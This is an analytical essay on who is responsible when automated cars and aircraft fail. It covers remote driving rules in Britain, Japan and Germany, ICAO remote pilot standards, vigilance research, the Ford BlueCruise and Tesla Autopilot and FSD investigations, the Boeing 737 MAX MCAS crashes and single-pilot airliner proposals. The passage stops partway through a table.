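The Law Commission found that British law does not clearly allow or forbid remote driving. A 1986 regulation requires a driver to have a full view of the road ahead, but it is unclear how that applies to a screen. The Commission advised the government to ban remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a safety driver is in the vehicle or the company has a special permit. For the longer term, it recommended licensing the organisation that runs the service.

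It defines a driver broadly, as anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates, or who monitors the vehicle in order to make an immediate safety intervention. A person who does any part of the driving task becomes responsible for all of it. A remote worker who presses a button isn't driving if the car then finds a place to pull over by itself, but she is driving if the button only makes the car brake in its lane. Her legal position can therefore depend on software she may not understand.

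The Commission recognised that this could be unfair, because a driver's criminal liability is much greater than an assistant's, and proposed a new defence for the individual driver. According to SCL's *Law Commission says that robust regulation needed*, remote drivers would answer for their driving as drivers inside a vehicle do, but not for faults beyond their control, such as connectivity problems. Autocar's *Clarity urgently needed in remote driving law, says review* also lists faulty equipment as an exception and notes that the company would face sanctions in those cases.

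The defence is harder to apply when a connection deteriorates gradually. Suppose Owen is driving an empty hire car from a control centre in Coventry. His picture freezes without warning just as a cyclist pulls out, and the car hits her before it can stop itself. He couldn't have foreseen or prevented the crash, so he should have the defence. Now suppose the picture had been stuttering for two miles, and he carried on at the same speed because he was behind schedule. He still had no control at the moment of impact, but he is responsible because he decided to carry on, just as a drunk driver is responsible because he decided to drink.

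If Owen's employer had disciplined him the week before for stopping over a poor connection, much of the blame would move to the employer. The Commission's proposed licence addresses this by requiring a safety case for the whole operation. The checklist has ten points, including the network, what the car does if communication fails, the design of the workstation, and staff training, health and rest. The regulator could enter and inspect the control centre. The company would commit an offence if it misrepresented or omitted safety information in its safety case.

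For the same reason, the Commission wants to ban people abroad from remotely driving vehicles in Britain. Some people had suggested that companies might set up centres in Estonia or Belarus, where drivers cost less. British police could not breathalyse a driver in Minsk in time, might never manage to extradite her, and would have no power to inspect her workplace. Distance matters here because it puts her beyond the reach of British law, however good her screen is. Several people who responded to the Commission pointed out that an international agreement could remove that objection.

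### Japan's supervisor

Japan has created a remote role with narrower duties. Since April 2023 its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. The vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who travels in the vehicle or sits at remote monitoring equipment.

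This supervisor isn't legally a driver, so the Act doesn't require a driving licence. She has to make sure that the monitoring equipment works and end the service at once if it doesn't. If police officers direct traffic, she has to see that the vehicle complies. After a crash she must call the fire service if anyone needs help, inform the police and send somebody to the scene. A person at a screen can carry out most of these tasks.

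The first service permitted under the Japanese rule, which ran small carts along a path in the town of Eiheiji, shows the advantage of giving a remote supervisor modest duties. In October 2023 one of the carts hit an unattended bicycle. Nobody was hurt, and the inquiry concluded that the recognition system had failed to identify the bicycle. Because the rule left the driving to the system, the operator had to explain the system's failure. If the rule had made the remote supervisor the driver, attention would have turned to why she hadn't braked.

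However, this arrangement gives the supervisor little power to prevent a crash. It suits slow carts on a fixed route better than taxis in heavy traffic, where a remote person will sometimes have to make decisions about the road.

### Remote pilots and the quality of the link

Remote operation requires more in aviation, because an aircraft can't stop and wait for advice. ICAO has written two sets of standards. One covers operators of remotely piloted aircraft and is due to apply from 26 November 2026. The other covers command and control (C2) links. Both apply to international flights by certificated aircraft, so most small drones fall outside them. ICAO standards bind states, which put them into national law or notify ICAO of any differences.

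The remote pilot in command has final authority over the flight, as a captain on board would. On a long flight, command may pass between pilots at different ground stations, sometimes in different countries. Without a handover procedure, each pilot could reasonably think the other was flying, so the operator needs one that leaves no doubt about who is in command at any moment.

The operator certificate covers the organisation around the pilot. The part of ICAO's *Annex 6* (2024) on remotely piloted aircraft sets standards for the remote crew, dispatchers, maintenance, communication equipment, the contents of the operations manual, and limits on flying and duty time. A remote pilot who is too tired to respond can cite a limit that the operator had to follow. The standards are a first edition, and ICAO expects to add more as the industry develops.

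Engineers use the term "required link performance" for how good a C2 link must be for a particular kind of flight. They usually specify four things:

- transaction time, the longest that a command and its response may take;
- continuity, the probability that an exchange, once begun, finishes within that time;
- availability, the proportion of time for which the link is usable when the pilot needs it;
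- integrity, the probability that a message arrives without an undetected error.

A link could be good enough for cruising over an ocean, where the pilot mostly sends a new height or heading, and still be too slow for an approach to a busy airport. The German ordinance sets one figure for the link on every road and adjusts the vehicle's speed. Aircraft can't slow down indefinitely, so aviation matches the link to the operation.

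ICAO's link standards also distinguish a brief interruption from a lost link. The operator sets a time after which the crew must treat the link as lost, and the aircraft then follows a preplanned procedure, such as flying to a particular airport. The remote pilot can't control the aircraft while the link is lost, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for its every movement. It's better to trace her responsibility back to the plan she approved before take-off, which she can still answer for.

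### EHang's passenger aircraft

China has approved an aircraft that carries people without a pilot on board. The EH216-S, made by the Guangzhou company EHang, has two seats and no flight controls for the passengers. China's civil aviation authority wrote special airworthiness conditions covering the aircraft, its data link and its ground station, and certified the design in October 2023. In March 2025 it gave two companies operator certificates that allowed them to carry paying passengers.

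The aircraft flies a route the operator has planned in advance. Staff on the ground prepare the flight, monitor it and respond to emergencies, but in normal operation nobody flies it by hand. Chinese national rules in force since January 2024 require a licence for anyone who controls an unmanned aircraft of this size. But the safety case depends mainly on the aircraft staying on its route and coping with failures, and much less on a person noticing a problem and flying around it.

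ICAO built its framework around a remote pilot who can manage the flight throughout, and has treated aircraft that don't allow a pilot to intervene as a separate class. The EH216-S is somewhere between the two. ICAO's new standards for international operators don't cover its short domestic flights.

Whether the person on the ground can help the passengers matters more to them than whether she is called a pilot. If she can see that a landing site has become unsafe and send the aircraft elsewhere, it is fair to hold her responsible for that choice. If she can only watch the aircraft carry out its program, the people who designed the aircraft and decided to fly it are responsible.

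### From paper to the control room

The main objection to this view is that a regulator approves the job as described, but the company controls the actual working conditions. A manager may cut a camera feed to save on data charges, as in the earlier case of the remote assistant Ines. Night shifts may be understaffed, and latency warnings may come so often that nobody reacts to them. The role still meets every condition on paper, so the worker looks more responsible than she is, and a carefully built role could become a more convincing moral crumple zone.

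Companies may also merge jobs that a design keeps apart. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) separate a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time, from a fleet manager, who oversees them all. They cite researchers who argue that one person can't do both jobs at once, because understanding a single vehicle's surroundings takes too much attention. They still accept that one person might hold both roles in a small fleet, but they doubt whether someone watching a whole fleet knows enough about any one vehicle to intervene safely.

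Even the detailed German ordinance leaves much to the employer. A remote driver counts as competent once she has taken part in the employer's training, and the ordinance requires no outside examination. She must confirm that she is ready before each drive. This can give her real power to refuse, but she may also confirm only because a customer is waiting and her supervisor is watching. She has an emergency stop, but using it often might hurt her career.

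Defenders of the view reply that authorities can audit these conditions through records of latency, staffing, rest periods and camera coverage, whereas no one can audit a private driver's attention. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt text, Germany's motor transport authority must carry out regular checks and can demand access to software and algorithms. It must withdraw its approval if the keeper gives false information or withholds essential data. The keeper must also fund independent research into how remote driving affects road safety and the remote drivers themselves, with yearly interim reports. The final report is due three years after the vehicle is registered, so no final report can be due before December 2028.

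This is a good answer for anything an inspector can measure, provided inspections are frequent enough. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the German digital industry association, calls a full check of autonomous vehicles every 90 days disproportionate because the vehicles diagnose themselves continuously. Self-diagnosis may work for brakes and sensors, but it can't detect that a supervisor is exhausted or that her manager discourages her from saying no.

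Records are also weak evidence of whether workers understand their role. An inspector could learn more by sending the control room a picture of an unreadable board and counting how many people press "yes". The German ordinance requires something close to this, since employers must regularly check their remote drivers on accompanied or recorded trips or in a simulator. But the employer runs the check and has a business reason to pass people it needs for the next shift.

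## Whether a person can keep watch over a system that seldom fails

Holding a driver or pilot responsible for everything an automated system does is fair only if people can notice its mistakes. Psychologists began to measure this ability in the 1940s, when Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators hunting for submarines missed signals that were plainly on the screen.

In experiments in Cambridge, Norman Mackworth sat people in front of a blank clock face. A pointer moved one step a second, but at rare and irregular moments it moved two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. The double steps were easy to see, yet people missed more of them as a two-hour session went on, and much of the decline in detection came in the first half-hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did far better, but a lone driver on a motorway has no one to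 take over during a rest.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask people to supervise the automation and do whatever the designers couldn't automate. Supervisors rarely do the job by hand, so their skills fade, yet they are most needed when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the most spending on operator training. Car owners get only a manual, whereas airlines do roughly what she suggested by training their pilots in simulators.

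People also learn not to watch a system that rarely fails. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this with a simulated flying task. People had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they also had to catch that system's failures. They missed far more failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures. Drivers who have only the road to watch may not do as well, because they tend to take up a second task when they are bored.

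A more reliable system can make the road safer or more dangerous, depending on how many more of its mistakes the driver misses. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million kilometres and the driver misses 2% of them, so two go uncorrected. A new version makes only 10. If the driver now misses 10%, one goes uncorrected and the road is safer. If she misses 30%, three go uncorrected and the road is more dangerous. The number of uncorrected mistakes is the number of mistakes multiplied by the share the driver misses, so an improvement makes the road safer only if the number of mistakes falls by a larger factor than that share rises. A regulator can learn how many mistakes the system makes by testing the car thoroughly, but must test people to learn what share they miss.

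### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers on a track. The researchers all worked for Volvo Cars, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

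Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an object they were looking straight at. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties did not prevent these crashes. The researchers attributed them to a mismatch of expectations, in which drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

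This result is awkward for any rule that relies on monitoring a driver's gaze. A driver looking at a stationary car with her hands on the wheel would pass Regulation 171's checks until she hit it, because a camera can detect that she is facing an obstacle but not that she is waiting for her own car to brake.

The 28% is a crash rate from a test track, not from ordinary roads. With only 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 39%. The figure also combines crashes into a car with crashes into a bag of rubbish, which people may mind hitting less. Drivers on a test track may also trust the organisers to keep them safe. Even so, if the true figure on the road were a tenth as high, a driver would still fail to correct about one in 36 of the car's dangerous mistakes while looking at it. Victor and colleagues advise carmakers either to build automation that does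 not rely on the driver, or to make it unmistakable that the driver must stay active and in charge.

### Newer evidence from simulators and ordinary roads

The most recent experiment supports part of this. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, put 48 regular drivers in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds. Each made four trips along a city street, by day and after dark, with and without hands-off assistance. Each trip included six events, such as a pedestrian who walked towards the road and either crossed or stopped at the kerb.

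When people drove manually, most reacted before a possible danger became a real one. With the assistance on, they were more likely to wait until the danger was real. The researchers had told them that the system could not detect any hazards, so they had good reason to stay alert. People might well wait even longer with a system that had handled the previous thousand pedestrians correctly.

Other simulator studies have mostly found no major difference in how well people perceive hazards with and without Level 2 assistance, according to Lee and colleagues. In one study, drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. The two groups did about equally well overall, but performance fell more steeply in the assisted group as the drive went on, a pattern similar to the one Mackworth found. The button task is also an easier test than a real drive, because each press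 reminds people that finding hazards is their job.

Studies of people in their own cars point more clearly towards distraction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American crash investigator, reviews several of them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Drivers handled phones and in-car screens more when Level 2 assistance was on, and they looked away from the road for longer at a time. A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues compared two generations of one maker's system and found considerably more of this behaviour with the later one, which could steer for longer without a break. This is close to a direct test of whether better automation makes people worse supervisors, and in this case drivers did supervise the better system less well.

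In a 2024 survey that the NTSB also cites, owners of three makes of car believed that doing other things while driving was safer with the driver assistance on than off. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one make to 52% for another. All the cars were Level 2 and their drivers had the same legal duty, so much of the difference probably comes from design and marketing.

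Paying someone to watch an automated system doesn't ensure that they will. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the employee in the driver's seat had been watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

### How well cars detect an inattentive driver

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partial driving automation systems in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Eleven systems were poor, two were marginal and one, Lexus's Teammate, was acceptable.

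IIHS engineers tested 14 systems by covering the cabin camera, hiding the driver's face, looking down at their laps and taking their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. A system should refuse to start in these conditions, or issue an alert if it is already on, but none did so every time. BMW's system did not react when the engineers covered the camera, and Mercedes's had no driver-facing camera.

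IIHS wants a warning through two senses, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, then a third kind of warning or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds have passed. Teammate gave its first warnings after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Tesla's Full Self-Driving nearly met the whole requirement. Seven systems did not give a two-sense warning within 15 seconds.

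IIHS also lowers the scores of cars that make decisions without the driver. It thinks the driver should start or confirm every lane change and be able to make small steering corrections without the system switching off, because physical involvement helps keep her attention on the road. The NTSB cites a 2024 study that found shared steering improved drivers' engagement but made lane-keeping less precise. UN regulators, by contrast, have allowed hands-off driving and lane changes that the system starts by itself.

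A rating describes a car's safeguards, not how often it crashes, and makers can improve the rating with a software update. IIHS tested Tesla software that predated the company's December 2023 recall. It also noted that at least one system did well in each group of requirements, so the remedies already existed. Ford's two systems came very close to passing the driver-monitoring tests, which makes what happened with one of them in early 2024 more troubling.

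### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise is Ford's hands-free Level 2 system for selected motorways. In February and March 2024, eight days apart, two Mustang Mach-Es with the system on hit stationary cars at night, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The NTSB recovered a record of where the Ford's driver was looking during the last five seconds before the crash, when the car was travelling at almost 75 mph.

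| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s, then impact |

He had been following directions to a charging station. BlueCruise warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The system gave a warning whenever a driver looked away for five seconds, but each glance at the road restarted the count, so it otherwise classed him as attentive and gave no warning. He later told Ford, perhaps sincerely, that he was definitely paying attention to the road.

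All three glances at the road were long enough to count under Regulation 171's minimum of 200 milliseconds, though the regulation separately requires carmakers to deal with drivers who keep looking away. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, sets a tougher test for its top marks. The car must warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB calculates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car built to that test should have warned him about his total time looking away.

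The crash also resembles the one Victor and colleagues staged. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, saw the Honda and changed lanes, which left the Honda in the Ford's path. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because false alarms could make it brake suddenly in fast traffic. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road but did not specifically mention this limitation. A driver who doesn't know about it can hardly compensate except by assuming that the car might ignore anything at any time, and after months of smooth driving she will have come to expect the opposite.

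In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. According to the gaze data, she looked towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A cabin camera image showed her holding a rectangular object, likely a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators sat another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone there. The system recorded each look as attention to the road, because the camera was on the steering column and could not detect anything between the wheel and the windscreen.

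The NTSB concluded that both drivers were distracted and relied too much on the automation. It also partly blamed the technology, which failed to detect the Honda in Texas and allowed the high speed in Philadelphia. It asked Ford to make its driver monitoring count short distractions cumulatively and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and it asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. The board can only make recommendations. Shepardson reported in spring 2026 that Ford promised to consider them seriously and pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk. NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time.

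The Philadelphia crash is weak evidence against supervision in general because it involved alcohol, and a drunk driver may crash any car. The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence because police found no sign that the driver was intoxicated. He had looked away for at least five seconds twice in the half-minute before the crash, and the car had warned him both times. But in the final five seconds, his glances at the screen each lasted less than two seconds, and the car classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

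### The Autopilot recall and what followed

NHTSA has data on far more crashes involving Tesla's systems. It began investigating Autopilot, the company's older assistance system, in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, it excluded more than half because there was too little data, Autopilot was off, another party was at fault or the crash was not relevant. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

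NHTSA closed the case in April 2024. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how readily it operated. The Washington Times (2024) quotes its finding of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA also called the resulting misuse foreseeable. This counts against the view that the driver is always responsible, because a manufacturer that can foresee drivers' inattention has a weaker claim that they alone are at fault.

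Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after meetings with NHTSA, to strengthen the controls and warnings. The agency's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) as remedied. That is a high completion rate for a recall, but it measures only how many cars received the new software.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a separate query into whether the software had changed what drivers do. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. Without knowing how far those cars had driven, we can't tell from the crashes whether the remedy helped. The agency's own test is more informative. With the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

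The two main investigations of Full Self-Driving (FSD) also suggest that a driver may not know when the system has stopped working properly. One of them, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concerns glare, fog and dust, and describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras could not see clearly, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

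In July, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to prevent a crash (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A driver can tell when the sun is in her eyes, but she can't tell from that whether it is impairing the camera. If the car has driven into low sun many times without trouble, she has little reason to expect trouble this time.

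The other investigation covers traffic violations, such as driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to TribLive. The number of violations had reached 80 by December 2025 (Electrek, 2026). Supervising a car at a red light is hard because a car that is about to run the light looks, until quite late, like one that is going to brake a little sharply. A driver who wants to be safe must therefore step in before she knows whether she needs to.

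| Subject of NHTSA's inquiry | Opened | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver engagement | 2021 | Closed in April 2024 after the recall |
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | Apparently still open |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars since 18 March 2026; request for more data on 2 July |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | Preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million cars; on 20 March 2026 NHTSA again extended some of Tesla's deadlines |

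NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation to find out whether there might be a defect. It moves to an engineering analysis when it has enough information to suggest that the problem may be real and significant, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains. Neither is a finding of fault, although an engineering analysis often comes before a recall.

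Reports of individual crashes need the same care. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal American crashes in federal filings in November, but redactions hide most of what the system or the driver did. The NTSB confirmed in July that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A Tesla may therefore crash because of something its driver did, even if FSD was switched on during the trip.

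### The case that supervised driving works

Volvo's test-track study, which critics of supervised driving often cite, also gives its defenders some support. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel. Most of the drivers also avoided crashing. The San Antonio driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at a screen, and a system that had kept his eyes on the road might have saved a life. Stricter monitoring can therefore prevent some crashes, even if it doesn't help a driver who stares at an obstacle and waits.

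People also get distracted in cars without assistance systems. If a driver looks at her phone for four seconds in such a car, nothing keeps the car in its lane. An assistance system may encourage her to look away more often but make each glance away less dangerous, so the number of crashes is a better measure of safety than the number of glances.

Carmakers rely on this argument. Tesla publishes figures showing that its cars travel much farther between crashes with its systems on than the American average. Much of the gap could appear even if the systems did nothing, because people use them most on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

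Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four in towns, whether the system is on or off. If 90% of the miles driven with the system on are on motorways, the crash rate for those miles will be 1.3 per million. If only 30% of the miles driven with it off are on motorways, the rate for those will be 3.1. The system would then seem to prevent more than half of crashes, even though it has no effect on them.

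The cars and their drivers differ too. The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, so many lack the automatic emergency braking that new Teslas have. Buyers of new electric cars are also unlikely to be teenagers in their first year of driving. Drivers may switch the system off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, so the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. A fair comparison would use cars of the same model and age, with similar drivers on the same kinds of road.

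In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied BMW and Nissan cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by emergency braking and similar features. The systems were older and simpler than Tesla's Full Self-Driving, so the studies don't rule out a benefit from the newest ones, but companies that claim a benefit still have to prove it.

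The crash counts are also incomplete, and a maker that fails to learn of some crashes will look safer than one that keeps good records. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency thinks may have led to under-reporting. After the BlueCruise crashes, the police and the NTSB needed Ford's help to establish that the system was on. American rules do not require cars to record this, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring it.

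In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or the driver was driving. These figures would be much better than the published ones, but in this part of the request NHTSA does not ask Tesla to separate motorways from city streets. RDW's comparison in Europe between cars with FSD Supervised and recent Teslas without it removes most of the difference in vehicle age. Outsiders cannot judge whether it also accounts for road type and driver until RDW publishes the figures.

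## Whether people respond as fast as certification assumes

Someone who notices a fault still has to identify it and respond correctly in time. Regulators often approve a design based on an assumption about how long that takes. For an airliner, the assumption can be a detail in the manufacturer's safety analysis, where pilots never see it. For cars that let the driver look away from the road, the best-known figure is ten seconds.

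### MCAS and the pilot it relied on

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too high, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS became active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

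A high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate MCAS. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop MCAS altogether, they had to flip two cutout switches. These disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, so the pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

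Boeing had to rate how dangerous it would be if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. For normal flight it chose "major", the second lowest of four grades. Under FAA guidance, a major failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. A system that relies on a single sensor is very unlikely to meet the standard for catastrophic failures, which is 10,000 times stricter.

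The grade stayed low because Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve increased force on the control column, and that trained crews would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing assessed pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, which sets off several other alarms at once.

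The NTSB gives no figure in seconds for "immediate". According to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX, from September 2020, federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and called the result catastrophic. As finally designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, which is about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in under ten.

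### What the crews faced

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. As the nose came up, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. His speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

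Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then the FAA had ordered a revised procedure that described the symptoms of this fault. MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain first used the trim switches to counter it about three seconds after the push ended, or some 12 seconds after it began, which is three times the four seconds in the guidance. After a second push, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have reconnected the trim motor. They made two brief trim corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

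On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault and landed safely. They countered MCAS several times before the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, the trouble returned almost at once, and he switched it off for good. The crew eventually did what Boeing expected, but not immediately, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit may have helped them.

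Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the two accident crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". He added that the board was not analysing the pilots' actions. In later comments on Ethiopia's final report, American investigators faulted the crew in that accident for how they used the trim and managed engine thrust. Even if this criticism is right, it doesn't justify the hazard analysis, which has to hold for crews who make ordinary mistakes while several alarms are going off.

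### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said the FAA should require Boeing to re-examine every MAX assessment that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, and to consider all the alarms a fault might cause. Where pilots might respond differently, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB recommended the same for other American airliner types and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

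Two of the recommendations are about how to check whether an assumption is right. A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop such methods with human factors experts and write them into its rules. The last two recommendations are for cockpit systems that show a crew which of several problems to deal with first.

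The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots, and barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying an airliner without an alerting system that helps the crew set priorities. In 2022 Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, but required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning.

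The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after requiring new software and simulator training. Shepardson reported from a 2019 hearing that the revised MCAS cannot operate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it acts only once unless the problem has completely gone away. The limit on repeated activation was probably the most valuable change, because a pilot who needs 12 seconds to respond no longer has to counteract MCAS twenty times.

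The general rules have changed more slowly. In 2024 the FAA revised its rule on system safety assessments, which requires a design to warn crews of unsafe conditions in time for them to act. GAMA (2023), the trade association for makers of private and business aircraft, sorted the recommendations that followed the accidents into twelve topics, including pilot response time and "representative pilots". The choice of pilots matters because a test pilot who is expecting a fault in a simulator will usually react faster than a tired first officer who is caught by surprise.

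### Faults that pilots do correct

Accident reports are a biased sample of what pilots do. If a generator fails but the crew deal with it and land on time, nobody opens an investigation. Airlines study such flights through the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which a trained observer sits in a spare cockpit seat. The observer records each problem the crew meet, each error they make and how they handle both. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

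A joint FAA and industry working group used these observations in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) and found that crews managed an aircraft malfunction on about one normal flight in five. The NASA psychologist Jon Holbrook and colleagues used that share for a rough calculation in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Airlines made about 244 million jet flights between 2007 and 2016, so pilots would have handled malfunctions on roughly 49 million of them. If human error played a part in 80% of the period's 388 accidents, or about 310, then pilots handled a malfunction some 157,000 times for each such accident.

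That ratio doesn't measure how many crashes pilots prevented or how fast they reacted. Many of the malfunctions were minor, and the aircraft would have landed safely even if the crew had done little about them. Pilots may also be more careful with an observer behind them. The audits do show that airliners routinely need people to sort out equipment faults, which is easy to overlook when the only published cases are failures.

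Some of those faults need a whole crew to handle. When an engine burst on a Qantas A380 after take-off from Singapore in 2010, debris damaged so many systems that the five pilots in the cockpit needed about 50 minutes to work through the warnings and procedures. They landed safely with 469 people on board. They had time because the aircraft could still fly, and they could divide the work among themselves.

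### One pilot at the controls

Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. Aircraft makers have proposed a cheaper arrangement called extended minimum crew operations, in which an airliner carries only two pilots and one sleeps during the cruise while the other flies alone. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for this between 2019 and 2022. EASA commissioned research led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre on whether it would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit.

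In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) listed what a normal crew does, from talking to controllers to handling a fire, then considered each task with one pilot resting. Their evidence came from earlier literature, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flying and faults. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes in the experiments, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. Current European guidance limits cockpit naps to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery.

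Several of the hazards come down to a mismatch between how soon help is needed and how soon it can arrive.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Useful consciousness after a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet | 15 to 30 seconds |
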